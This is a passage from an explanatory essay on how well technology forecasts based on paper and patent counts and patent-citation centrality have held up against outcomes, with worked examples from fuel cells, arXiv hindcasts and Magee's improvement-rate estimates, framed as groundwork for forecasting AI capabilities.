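# What retrospective audits of patent- and publication-based technology forecasts teach about forecasting AI capabilities

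## What papers and patents are used to predict, and how the predictions are checked

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques will exist, how well they will work and when they will arrive. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) traces the modern practice to 1945, when a group led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology and its implications for the US Army Air Forces. Forecasters of that era mostly asked experts. As databases of scientific papers and patents grew and became searchable, analysts could also count the documents, trace the citations between them or search their texts for words that were becoming more common, and treat the results as early signs of new technologies. Forecasts based on these counts, citations or texts are called bibliometric forecasts.

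### What the documents record

Scientists and engineers usually describe a technology in public, dated documents well before anyone can buy it. A paper records a finding that its authors thought worth claiming and that a journal's referees accepted. A patent records an invention and gives its owner the right to stop others from using it for a limited time in return for publishing how it works. Neither records whether a product went on sale or was any good, so both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the forecaster wants to know.

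The textbook order is paper, then patent, then product. One well-known scheme, the Technology Life Cycle indicators of Watts and Porter, assigns a database to each stage. Basic research should appear in the Science Citation Index, applied research in the Engineering Index, development work in patent records and practical use in newspapers. If technologies followed this order, a surge in scientific papers would predict patents, and a surge in patents would predict products. Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested the idea on three technologies by counting how many items in each database had the technology's name in the title each year. They concluded that the sequence can appear when the new ideas come from science, but that it is not a general model. Critics of the "linear model" of innovation would expect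 this, because engineers often get something to work before explaining it, as they did with the steam engine.

The lags vary, just as the order does. Peer review delays papers. Patent offices generally publish applications eighteen months after filing, so the most recent part of any patent series is incomplete and can look like a decline. After publication, there is no standard interval. The National Research Council committee contrasts software with agricultural genetics, where development times and product lives are quite different. A lag measured in one of these fields is of little use for forecasting the other.

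The counts also change for reasons unrelated to technology. The Science Citation Index covers only journals with enough standing, and when it adds journals, a field seems to grow even if research has not increased. Its abstracts and keywords are searchable only from 1991, so a count that includes them is liable to jump in that year. Järvenpää and colleagues list several problems with patents, drawn from earlier work. Many inventions are never submitted for a patent, and some kinds are not patentable. Some patents exist only to keep competitors out of an area. Firms may delay applications until a more favourable policy takes effect, then file them all at once. Patenting habits vary so much between industries that a raw comparison of, say, drugs with software may mostly measure those habits. Analysts still use patents because no other source offers so much data in such detail.

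### Four different targets

An analyst counting documents about batteries might be trying to predict any of four things, and it matters a good deal which.

One is the amount of research. The analyst might fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling, to the yearly number of battery patents and read off when the growth will slow. Another is the improvement rate, the constant k in the formula

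performance = starting performance × e^(kt),

with t in years. Moore's law, in its familiar version, has the number of components on a chip doubling every two years. That makes k equal to ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35, which is growth of roughly 41% a year. Some researchers estimate k for a whole technology from its patent centrality, a measure of how many citation paths between other patents run through a given one.

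A forecaster may instead want to know which technical approach will succeed. In 1906 a steam-powered car set the land speed record at 127 miles per hour. Steam cars were quieter than petrol cars, and more people understood how to service them, but petrol won. The National Research Council committee uses the case to ask why forecasters of the time did not see how much depended on the outcome. Citation counts might not have helped them much, because a technology gets few citations when few people appreciate its importance.

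Lastly, some forecasts predict the date of an event. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1975 forecast that a US system of relay satellites would be transmitting data at gigabit rates by 2000.

Success at predicting one of these is weak evidence of success at predicting another. Papers may multiply because a government has started paying for them, while the devices they describe get no better. A correct improvement rate can be turned into a date only after someone has decided what level of performance counts as arrival and measured how far away it is. The National Research Council committee's definition of technology forecasting covers invention, timing, performance and the rate of diffusion, but not the amount of research. Hardly anyone outside research management wants to know how many papers there will be,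 so predicting that number is useful to most people only if it helps predict the other three.

### How an audit works

An audit is a systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened. The most convincing audits score advance forecasts, which are forecasts published before the outcome was known, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. These audits can take a long time. Muehlhauser points out that an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due when he published his findings in 2005.

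A hindcast avoids the delay. The auditor applies the method to data up to some past date, say 1990, and compares the forecast with what happened next. Repeating this with different cut-off dates can produce dozens of forecasts from a single series. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with historical data on 53 technologies. They obtained a distribution of errors and a formula for how it changes as the forecast reaches further ahead, which is far more useful than knowing only whether a forecast was right or wrong.

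A common score for forecasts of a quantity is the mean percentage error, which is the average of the absolute errors, each taken as a percentage of the true value. Suppose a method forecasts prices of $120, $45 and $80 for three components, and the actual prices turn out to be $100, $50 and $200. The errors are 20%, 10% and 60%, so the mean percentage error is 30%. A price forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount, so a single large overestimate may dominate the average. For quantities that grow or shrink exponentially, auditors often compare logarithms instead, so that forecasting double the true value is penalized as much as forecasting half of it.

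An error of 30% can be judged only against a baseline, a simple rule that a method has to beat to be worth using. If continuing the recent trend would have given an error of 25% on the same three prices, the method did worse than the baseline. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the baseline can be random guessing, which Tetlock compared his experts with. On average, it gets half of the two-way questions right and a third of the three-way ones. Without a baseline, a forecaster can build a good record by sticking to easy questions. Muehlhauser found that the long-range exercises he looked at seldom allowed for such a comparison.

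When a forecast gives a probability or a range, an auditor can also check its calibration, that is, whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2050 solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of energy a year, with a median of about 85 (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). This is a 90% prediction interval, so if the forecasters are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the intervals they publish at that level will contain the true figure. The solar outcome alone can't show whether they are, since even a perfect forecaster should miss one time in ten. Calibration also doesn't show how informative a forecast is. Giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict a toss, and a wide enough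 range will always contain the true figure. The top of the solar range is sixteen times the bottom, which may be an honest measure of what anyone can know about 2050, but it leaves planners with very different outcomes to prepare for.

### How an audit can flatter a method

Hindcasts, unlike advance forecasts, are open to leakage, in which information from after the cut-off date gets into the data from before it. Patent records downloaded today for the years up to 1990 differ from what an analyst would have seen in 1990, because the old patents have since collected citations and patent offices have moved some of them into classes that did not exist at the time. Even the search term can leak information, because a field's current name may have caught on only after the field succeeded. Leakage is subtler when an analyst tries ten variants of a formula on the full record and then tests the best-fitting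 one on data already used to choose it.

Retrospective checks can make the mistake of studying only winners. Suppose patents grew fast before nine of ten celebrated technologies took off, but grew just as fast in 90 fields that came to nothing. An analyst who studied only the ten celebrated technologies would see a 90% success rate, while an investor who backed every fast-growing field would have been right nine times in 99, or one time in eleven. Failures are hard to find because few people keep recording the price of a product that doesn't sell. The National Research Council committee argued that understanding why technologies fell short of their creators' hopes can matter as much as understanding why others succeeded, and wanted forecasting systems to hold enough history for both.

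Vaguely worded forecasts are hard to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Delta Scan, a British government project, expected government, industry, retailers and consumers to be making wide use of radio tags to track objects by 2015. The date is exact, but "widely used" is vague. Whether such forecasts pass can depend on how strict the judge is. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

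*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed before it could be scored. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than the rest but came true about as often. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that different judges would have reached the same scores.

### How seldom anyone checks

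In many of the forecasting exercises Muehlhauser looked at, nobody seems to have had a concrete plan to score the forecasts. As far as he could tell, neither the people behind the most prominent long-range studies nor their funders ever checked how the forecasts had done. He found a few systematic audits by others, but thought they all had many of the faults described above. A follow-up study he commissioned was also hard to learn from.

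In *Quantitative Analysis of Technology Futures*, Ciarli, Coad and Rafols (2015) gathered 64 quantitative techniques from earlier surveys and examined 26 of the most relevant, including some newer ones. They did not rank the techniques by success because they knew of no systematic way to compare them. They cite an earlier analysis of 886 foresight exercises, which found no clear pattern in how practitioners chose their methods. Much of the choice apparently came down to intuition, impulse or inexperience with the alternatives. They find it ironic that researchers who evaluate other technologies do not evaluate their own. They class the analysis of papers and patents as a way of gathering data, so forecasters still need another method to draw conclusions about the future. They also conclude that forecasting techniques are usable only over quite short horizons, but the main attraction of papers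 and patents is the prospect of a long warning.

The National Research Council committee was ambivalent about accuracy. It held that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, whether or not it comes true. This view has some merit, since a warning that people heed may prevent the thing it warned of. But usefulness is much harder to judge than accuracy, which makes it easier for a forecaster to excuse a poor record. The committee did urge the operators of forecasting systems to test their methods on past data and to compare old forecasts with outcomes, but its own review of existing systems shows that practice was far from this. One system, TechCast, had been collecting experts' predictions since 1998 and covered 70 areas of technology. The committee praised its simplicity and international panel, and criticized it for working only in English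 and not explaining how it screened its topics, but did not mention how many of its predictions had come true among its strengths or weaknesses.

### The measures used for AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence also use papers and patents, but they rely more on other measures, such as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, on which researchers score AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes one system from another.

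Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It measures an input, so a forecaster who starts from it still has to estimate how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. At the 50% rate, a system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

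Energy, materials and biotechnology have decades of outcomes for checking old forecasts, far more than AI has. The first question is whether forecasts from papers and patents in those fields did better than extending a measured trend, and for which of the four targets. The second is how much of the answer applies to forecasting AI capabilities.

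## Growth curves fitted to counts of papers and patents

A popular way to forecast from document counts is to fit an S-curve to them. The method requires only a database, a search term and a curve-fitting program, and it estimates how large a research field will become and when most of its growth will be over. Analysts have applied it to fuel cells and, in 2018, to patents on language processing, among other subjects.

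### How the fit works

Counting papers and patents starts with choosing search terms. In *Analyzing the Direct Methanol Fuel Cell technology in portable applications*, Suominen and Tuominen studied small fuel cells that make electricity directly from methanol. They knew of no published query for the subject, so they developed one by trial and error. It matched documents that mentioned "fuel cell" and either "direct methanol fuel cell" or the abbreviation DMFC. They searched the Science Citation Index for papers and the European Patent Office's public database for patents.

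The analyst then counts the matching documents in each year and fits a logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

N(t) is the number of documents in year t, L is the ceiling, r sets the speed of early growth, and t0 is the midpoint, when the count reaches half the ceiling. Long before t0, the count grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, about 35% if r is 0.3, and long after t0 it is almost flat. A computer program adjusts L, r and t0 until the curve passes as close as possible to the counts. The year of maturity depends on how maturity is defined. If it means 90% of the ceiling, the curve gets there ln 9 ÷ r years after the midpoint, which is 7.3 years when r is 0.3.

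Some analysts fit the curve to the running total of documents instead of the yearly count. A running total levels off only when research has nearly stopped, whereas a yearly count levels off when research continues at a steady pace. Running totals also look smoother, because they can never fall and each year's figure includes all the earlier ones, so a close fit to a running total is less impressive than it looks.

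The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A logistic curve grows fastest at 50% of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, the main alternative, grows fastest at about 37%. If a field's growth peaks in the year it produces 500 papers, the ceiling would be 1,000 papers a year under a logistic curve and about 1,360 under a Gompertz curve.

### Why early counts cannot fix the ceiling

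People most want a forecast when a technology is young, and that is when the fit is least able to provide one. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the exponential term, and the formula is very nearly

N(t) ≈ L e^(−r t0) × e^(rt).

The ceiling L and the midpoint t0 now appear only in the combination L e^(−r t0), so multiplying the ceiling by ten and moving the midpoint later by ln 10 ÷ r years gives the same early curve. For example, with r = 0.3, a curve with its midpoint at year 20 has the same early path as one with ten times the ceiling and a midpoint at about year 27.7.

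| Year | Documents per year, ceiling 1,000 | Documents per year, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 47 | 50 |
| 15 | 182 | 218 |
| 20 | 500 | 909 |
| 30 | 953 | 6,676 |
| 40 | 998 | 9,758 |

In year 10 the curves differ by about two documents. A yearly count of around 50 would typically vary by about seven through chance alone, so nobody could tell from the data which curve the field was on. By year 15 the gap is large enough to notice, but the fitting program can also adjust r, and a slightly lower r hides part of the gap. By year 20 the difference is obvious, but by then a field with the lower ceiling has already reached half that ceiling.

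A good fit doesn't show which ceiling is right. Analysts often report R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. If the true counts for years 0 to 10 lie exactly on the curve with the lower ceiling, the curve with the higher ceiling still fits them with an R² of 0.997.

The estimated year of maturity is less error-prone than the estimated ceiling. In this example, a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the estimated year by 7.7 years. The shift is larger in slower-growing fields, and would be about 24 years in one that grows 10% a year.

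One way around the problem is to choose the ceiling by judgement. Suominen and Tuominen used a version of the logistic curve known as the Fisher–Pry model, f = 1 / (1 + c e^(−bt)), where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached by time t. Once the ceiling is chosen, a plot of ln(f / (1 − f)) against time should be a straight line with slope b. This makes the fitting easy, but it means the analyst has assumed the ceiling, which is half of what the forecast is supposed to provide.

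Suominen and Tuominen's curve fitted the papers with an R² of 0.99 and the patents with 0.94. It led them to expect the rapid growth in papers to end by 2014, when patents would be only halfway to their ceiling. As the two curves above show, an R² of 0.99 is compatible with a wide range of dates, so it isn't strong support for 2014.

### A test against a simple baseline

Researchers have found S-curves in the past growth of many fields, but forecasting growth that is still under way is much harder than fitting a curve to it afterward. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found no earlier work that had directly compared S-curve forecasts of document counts with another method, so they ran a large hindcast in *Beyond S-curves*. They used monthly counts of papers posted to the preprint site arXiv in 148 of its subject categories, such as machine learning, mathematical physics and genomics.

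They made two forecasts for each category. One used only the first third of the record, to imitate an emerging technology, and the other used the first two-thirds, to imitate an established one. They fitted an S-curve to each of the resulting 296 windows of data, forecast the next three years, and compared the forecast with the number of papers actually posted.

The baseline was an ARIMA model (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard tool for forecasting any series of numbers. The version they used was

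y(t) = c + φ y(t − 1) + ε(t) + θ ε(t − 1).

The model predicts this month's count from a constant, a fraction φ of last month's count, and a correction for how far off last month's prediction was. ε is the part of each month's count that the model failed to predict. The model has no ceiling or midpoint and includes no assumptions about life cycles. More elaborate versions would not run reliably because some of the series were too short, so this was an undemanding benchmark.

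Across all 296 windows, the mean percentage error was 985% for the S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, while the medians were 36% and 38%. The two methods were about equally accurate in a typical window, but the S-curves made enormous errors in a few.

Glavackij and colleagues traced the worst forecasts to false growth spurts. An S-curve always contains a period of rapid growth. If the counts so far are flat, the fitting program still has to put that period somewhere, and it can often improve the fit slightly by starting it in the last few months of data, where a small random rise looks like the start of rapid growth. A forecast that grows 10% a month for three years ends at 31 times the starting count, and one that grows 20% a month ends at about 700 times. The curve's ceiling would normally limit this growth, but flat data contain no information about where the ceiling is. In genomics, where researchers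 were posting fewer than 20 papers a month, the S-curve predicted a surge that never came, while ARIMA stayed close to the actual numbers.

They also trained a neural network on many categories at once and tested all three methods on a small set of categories left out of its training. This set makes it possible to separate early windows from late ones.

| Method | Early windows: mean error (median) | Late windows: mean error (median) |
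|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 5,876% (43%) | 35% (23%) |
| ARIMA | 60% (52%) | 50% (27%) |
| Neural network | 43% (32%) | 39% (25%) |

All of the catastrophic S-curve errors in this set came from early windows. In the late windows, the S-curve had the lowest mean and median errors of the three methods. Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over S-curves for practitioners in general, which seems too strong given these figures. However, the set contains at most about fifteen categories, and the S-curve had the worst median error in the late windows when error was measured in papers instead of percentages. The safest reading is that S-curves are competitive once a good part of the growth has happened, but can produce very large errors before that.

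A human analyst would probably throw out an S-curve forecast of hundredfold growth in three years, or cap the ceiling at something plausible, and without those cases the S-curve's average in early windows would look much more ordinary. But the forecast would then depend on the analyst's sense of what is plausible. The neural network's success in early windows should also be given less weight, because Glavackij and colleagues held back whole categories from its training, but not later years. When it forecast a category from, say, 2005, it had already been trained on what other categories did after 2005, which is a form of leakage. This doesn't affect the comparison between S-curves and ARIMA, since both used only the data in the window.

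"Early" here also means early in the website's records, which is not always early in a technology's life. Mathematical physics, for example, was already an established subject in the 1990s. So the test measures how well each method works with a short record.

Most importantly, the forecasts were scored on the number of papers, which Glavackij and colleagues call a proxy for technological development. None of their scores measures whether a device got faster, cheaper or more reliable. A category can also grow because more of its researchers start posting papers there. A forecaster could therefore score best and still know nothing about performance. The number of patents in a field is also a poor guide to how fast its technology improves. Forecasters who fit S-curves to installed solar or wind capacity at least predict a quantity that people want to know.

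### What happened to fuel cells

Forecasters often applied this method to fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or another fuel without burning it. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened.

*Forecasting emerging technologies* (Daim, Rueda and colleagues, 2006) was one of the earliest attempts to combine document counts with established forecasting methods. New technologies have no history of sales or performance to extrapolate, so Daim and colleagues used papers and patents instead. They forecast how technologies in fuel cells, food safety and optical storage would spread. To do this, they fitted S-curves to the number of patents and combined them with scenarios, analogies and system dynamics, which simulates how quantities feed back on one another.

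Daim and colleagues concluded that the results of their three applications helped to validate the methods, but it is hard to see how, since in 2006 there were no outcomes to compare the forecasts with. The applications did show that an analyst can combine the methods to produce a forecast. The weak step is inferring adoption from patents, because a patent curve contains no information about what buyers will pay or what else they could buy, so the modeller has to supply it.

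Huang and Yang's *A Scientometric Study of Fuel Cell Based on Paper and Patent Analysis* found 20,758 papers and 8,112 US patents on fuel cells from 1991 to 2010. Both rose over the period, papers faster than patents, so a forecast of more fuel-cell research would have been correct.

Adoption of fuel-cell vehicles did not follow the growth in research. In 2002 an industry body, the Fuel Cell Commercialization Conference of Japan, projected five million fuel-cell vehicles in Japan by 2020. Around 2021 the International Energy Agency put the number worldwide at a little over 40,000. Sales of fuel-cell cars then fell in both 2023 and 2024, according to *Will Fuel Cell Electric Vehicles Boom or Bust* (2025) by the consultancy IDTechEx, which still forecasts that the market will grow more than sixtyfold between 2025 and 2045. The Japanese figure came from a roadmap, not a patent curve, so its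 failure doesn't count directly against Daim and colleagues, but it does show that growth in research was little guarantee of adoption.

Laptops offer a clearer test because the forecast named a winning technology. In *A foresight based on scientific indicators*, Daim and Jordan (2008) searched for patents on fuel cells and lithium batteries and examined which countries filed them, what areas the work covered, and how quickly each technology was turning over. They concluded that fuel cells promised to replace lithium batteries in laptops, but laptops still run on lithium batteries.

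The commercial record of portable fuel cells already looked poor at the time. Toshiba had suggested that it would have them on the market in 2005, and Samsung had promised a laptop docking station by the end of 2007. Suominen and Tuominen report that neither plan worked out. About 9,000 portable fuel cells shipped worldwide in 2008, most of them for toys and demonstrations. One German company, Smart Fuel Cell, found a real market in recreational vehicles. Elsewhere, fuel cells struggled because batteries kept improving, with the energy they could store expected to rise by 5 to 10% a year, and because buyers cared more about size and weight than about running costs.

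Daim and Jordan studied the patents of both technologies, so overlooking the rival doesn't explain the forecast's error. Patents show where companies are putting effort, and companies may put the most effort into a technology because it doesn't work well enough yet.

Patent trends have also matched what happened later. *Patent-based technology forecasting* (Ranaei, Karvonen and colleagues, 2016) compared electric and hydrogen vehicles using patents from 1990 to 2010 and found that electric vehicles were developing faster. Battery cars are now far ahead of hydrogen cars, but they were already well ahead when the paper came out, so this was not an advance forecast.

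The word "maturity" causes particular confusion in this literature. *Fuel-Cell Electric Vehicles*, a study of papers and patents from 1999 to 2019, concluded that research topics in the field had reached maturity, but described the cars as "not commercially available". A few models were on sale by then, in small numbers. Research on a product can level off without the product ever becoming common, but someone who read only that the field was mature might easily assume that hydrogen cars were widespread.

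The count itself is the right target for one use, patent strategy, because a company deciding where to file its next patents wants to know how crowded each area will be. Chen, Chen and Lee (2011), in *Technology forecasting and patent strategy of hydrogen energy and fuel cell technologies*, fitted logistic curves to patent counts to advise companies on that strategy.

### Whether papers, patents and news come in order

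A rise in papers might still be an early sign of patents and products, even if counts can't predict performance and we don't know where the growth curve will level off. Glavackij and colleagues chose papers as their data partly for this reason. They cite earlier work in which trends appeared in scientific articles four to five years before they appeared in patents, and nine years before they appeared in news articles and web searches.

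Individual technologies do not follow that timetable. Järvenpää and colleagues recorded the year each technology's name first appeared in a title in each database.

| Technology | Science papers | Engineering papers | US patents | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cladding | 1980 | 1981 | 1993 | 2006 |
| Blue LED | 1975 | 1976 | 1988 | 1983 |
| Biodiesel | 1992 | 1992 | 1995 | 1992 |

Only laser cladding, a way of coating metal parts using a laser, followed the textbook order, with thirteen years between the first paper and the first patent. Blue LEDs were in the news five years before their first patent. Biodiesel reached newspapers and scientific journals in the same year, which makes sense for a fuel that farming organisations were promoting and that relied on conventional chemistry. Papers came first, or joint first, in all three cases, but the first patent followed three to thirteen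 years later.

First appearances are also a limited test of the original scheme, which predicts that basic research will peak first, applied research a little later, and so on. One early article shows only that somebody had started using the technology's name. Titles are a particularly rough guide to patents, since an inventor can patent a blue LED under a title that mentions only semiconductors.

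In Suominen and Tuominen's data on methanol fuel cells, papers and patents rose at the same time. They still thought the case supported the textbook order, in which patents follow papers, because they expected patents to level off later. That lag was in the extrapolated part of the curves, so it came from the fitted ceilings rather than the observed counts.

Verkruijsse's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How to predict the development of breakthrough technologies* (2010), looked at whole histories instead of first appearances for 14 breakthroughs in materials and medicine, including nylon, the polio vaccine and Viagra. Scientific papers and news stories about them tended to increase in parallel, whereas in the textbook scheme papers decline as news takes over. The sample is small and comes from two industries, and Verkruijsse acknowledges that the searches picked up much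 irrelevant material. Still, together with the three technologies above, it suggests that papers often appear early, but that the time until anything else happens varies too much to use in a forecast.

According to the hype cycle, a theory of news coverage that the consultancy Gartner made popular, attention to a new technology shoots up, collapses in disappointment, and then recovers slowly as useful products appear. If this pattern were regular, a forecaster could use a slump in news coverage as a sign that useful products were a few years away.

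Verkruijsse's thesis roughly checks whether news coverage tracks events by comparing the pattern of news stories about each technology with the dates of its invention, market introduction and start of large-scale production. The two visibly matched in about half the cases. This result would be mildly encouraging if the sample had included failures, but all 14 technologies succeeded.

Fuel cells are harder for the hype-cycle theory to explain. Patent applications for hydrogen fuel cells grew quickly from 2001 to 2005 and again from 2015 to 2020. The first surge looks like the hype and the second like the recovery, so an analyst who trusted the theory in 2020 would have expected sales to climb. Within three years, sales of fuel-cell cars were falling. A defender of the theory can reply that the recovery is only late, or that it will come in trucks instead of cars. Because the theory gives no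 dates, that reply is always available, which makes the hype cycle very hard to test as a forecast. A single S-curve also fits this history poorly, because it allows for only one surge. A curve fitted during the lull between the two surges would have put the ceiling on patent applications too low.

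## Rates of improvement estimated from patent citations

Citations between patents may be a better guide than patent counts to how fast a technology improves. The MIT engineer Christopher Magee began measuring technologies' improvement rates in 2003. According to MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change* (2015), he turned to patents in 2010, when he realized that the US patent record was one of the most comprehensive sources of information on technology. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, estimated that an experienced user could get a technology's improvement rate from patents in under three hours. Finding enough performance data might take more than thirty hours, and for many technologies the data don't exist.

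### Domains and their measured rates

Magee's group estimates a separate rate for each technological domain, meaning a set of artifacts that do one job using one recognisable body of knowledge. Solar panels and wind turbines both generate electricity but rely on different science, so they are separate domains.

The group finds a domain's patents using two classification systems, the US patent office's own and an international one. The office used to file each patent under both. An analyst uses keywords to find the best-fitting class in each system, then keeps only the patents that belong to both classes. For milling machines, these are US class 409 and international class B23C. For solar panels, they are a US class for batteries and an international class for semiconductor devices, and the overlap contains 5,203 patents. Someone then reads a sample to estimate what share are about the technology.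 For solar panels, it was 85%. The group previously chose patents by reading thousands of them, and two readers could end up with entirely different sets.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists a measured improvement rate for each domain. Researchers collected figures on a measure that matters to users, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They kept only the values that set a new record and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those values over time. The slope of that line is the improvement rate, k. The researchers write k as a percentage, so 0.095 becomes 9.5% a year. For slow technologies this is nearly the same as ordinary annual growth, but a k of 65%, the highest in the set, means performance grows by 92% a year. Some series are very short. The rate for fuel cells, for example, comes from five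 data points, the last from 1996.

### Patent counts against citations

Benson and Magee compared the measured improvement rates of 28 technology domains with ten features of their patents. The number of patents correlated only weakly with the improvement rate (r = 0.33), which could easily be chance. Industrial 3D printing had 251 patents and improved by 38% a year, while computer processors had 149,491 and improved by 36%. Benson overstated the result when he told MIT News that there was "almost zero correlation", because with 28 domains the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.33 means that patent counts account for only about a tenth of the variation in improvement rates. The test used the total number of patents, not its growth, so it doesn't show whether a surge in patenting is related to improvement rates.

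Domains whose patents cited more scientific papers did not improve significantly faster (r = 0.20). This surprised Benson and Magee, who suggested that science may affect technology slowly, through the education of inventors, in ways that citations do not measure.

The best single predictor was how often later patents cited a domain's patents in their first three years, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. Benson and Magee combined this average, C, with the average publication year of the domain's patents, Y. Together the two accounted for 64% of the variance in k:

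k = 0.0155Y + 0.141C − 31.197

The original article rounded the coefficient of Y to 0.02. Because Y is around 2000, this small rounding causes a large error. For a domain with average values of Y and C, the printed equation gives an improvement rate of about 930% a year instead of the correct 23%. Benson and Magee published more exact coefficients in a *Correction* in 2016.

Even with the right coefficients, the equation can give negative rates because it is linear. A negative rate would mean that a technology is getting worse. The equation's estimates also rise over time. If a domain has received the same number of patents every year since 1976, its average publication year moves forward by six months every year. Over a decade, this adds almost eight percentage points to the estimated k, even though the approach assumes that k is roughly constant.

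### From centrality to a rate

*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) replaced both variables with one based on patent centrality, which depends on the citation paths through a patent. If patent C cites patent B, and B cites patent A, then a path from C to A runs through B. A patent's centrality is the number of paths leading back from it to earlier patents multiplied by the number leading forward to later ones, so a patent with five paths back and eight forward scores 40. A patent with a high score connects a lot of later work to a lot of earlier work.

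Raw scores are misleading because older patents have had more time to collect citations, and because citing habits change. The calculation of a domain's average centrality, X, therefore takes several steps:

1. Calculate the centrality of every US patent.
2. For each patent in the domain, average the centrality of the patents it cites, as it stood a year earlier.
3. Rewire the citation network at random 1,000 times and recalculate that average each time. Express the real average as a number of standard deviations above or below the random ones. If the real average is 40, and the random ones have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the result is 1.5.
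4. Rank the result among those of all patents filed in the same year, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
5. Average these ranks over all the patents in the domain.

A new patent cites others from the start but may go years before anyone cites it, so scoring the patents it cites avoids a long wait. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) found that patents collect citations significantly more slowly than scientific papers do, and that a different centrality measure, adjusted for age, identified important patents earlier than citation counts did. This is some independent support for using centrality, although it concerns single inventions and not the progress of whole technologies.

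A regression on the 30 domains with measured rates then converts X into an estimate of k. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use

k ≈ e^(6.217X − 4.974).

For X = 0.5, the exponent is 3.109 − 4.974 = −1.866 and k is about 0.15, so performance doubles every four and a half years. For X = 0.7, the exponent is −0.622 and k is about 0.54, so performance doubles every fifteen or sixteen months. Each increase of 0.1 in X multiplies the estimated rate by almost 1.9, so a small error in X can change the estimate considerably. Across the measured domains, X ranges from 0.27 for milling machines to 0.78 for electronic computation.

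The published estimates are 12 to 17% higher than this formula gives because the group adds a correction for variance. The regression predicts the average logarithm of k, and converting that back into a rate gives a figure below the average rate. With the correction, X = 0.5 gives a k of about 0.17.

### How well the estimates match

Triulzi and colleagues chose and tested their predictor by repeatedly splitting the 30 domains at random, fitting a regression to 15 of them and using it to predict the improvement rates of the other 15. They did this for every year up to 2015, each time using only the patents granted by then. Centrality gave the most accurate predictions and was the least sensitive to which domains and years they used. It accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

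The estimates in Triulzi and Magee's data are within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. Guessing 15% a year for every domain, which is the geometric mean of the measured rates, would be within a factor of two for 13. The citations therefore contain information about rates of improvement, and they are most useful for telling fast technologies from slow ones. Ten domains have estimates above 25% a year, and nine of those did improve that fast. However, both the formula and the 15% figure come from these same domains, so both would probably do worse on new ones.

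Errors in the measured rates explain some of the misses. Benson and Magee estimated that, because k is hard to measure, even a perfect theory would account for only 80 to 84% of the variance. They acknowledge that this estimate relies on subjective judgements, but if it is about right, 64% is quite good.

The random splits test whether the method works on unfamiliar domains, but not whether it predicts the future. Only three of the 30 performance series continue past 2009, and the one for passenger aircraft ends in 1975, before the first patent in the data. When patents granted up to 2005 produce the right rate, they are mostly matching progress that had already happened. Benson and Magee's claim that their equation works for 12 years into the future has the same weakness, because although older patents gave similar correlations with k, the values of k still came from the same historical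 series. An accurate past rate is also a good forecast if the technology's rate stays constant for decades, which researchers can test with long records of costs but not with patents.

Reusing the domains is also a problem. Benson and Magee tested ten measures on 28 domains. An intermediate version of the method, fitted to 28 domains, combined centrality with growth in the number of highly cited patents. Triulzi and colleagues then compared another set of candidates on 30 domains, nearly all of them the same ones. Splitting the domains at random guards against overfitting the coefficients, but every domain still influenced the choice of predictor. A clean test would use domains that had not been used to choose or fit any of the predictors.

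The 30 domains may also be unusual, because people cared enough about each one to record its performance for years. Benson and Magee suggest that slowly improving technologies may drop out early, before they attract many patents or much study. If so, the method is based mainly on technologies that survived, and its estimates for struggling new technologies deserve less trust.

### Energy, materials and biotechnology

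The match looks rather different within a single industry.

| Domain | Measured rate | Estimate from centrality | Performance measure and years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 16.1% | Watts per dollar, 1968–2009 |
| Wind turbines | 9.2% | 6.6% | Watts per dollar, 1970–2011 |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 12.1% | Energy per kilogram, 1970–2004 |
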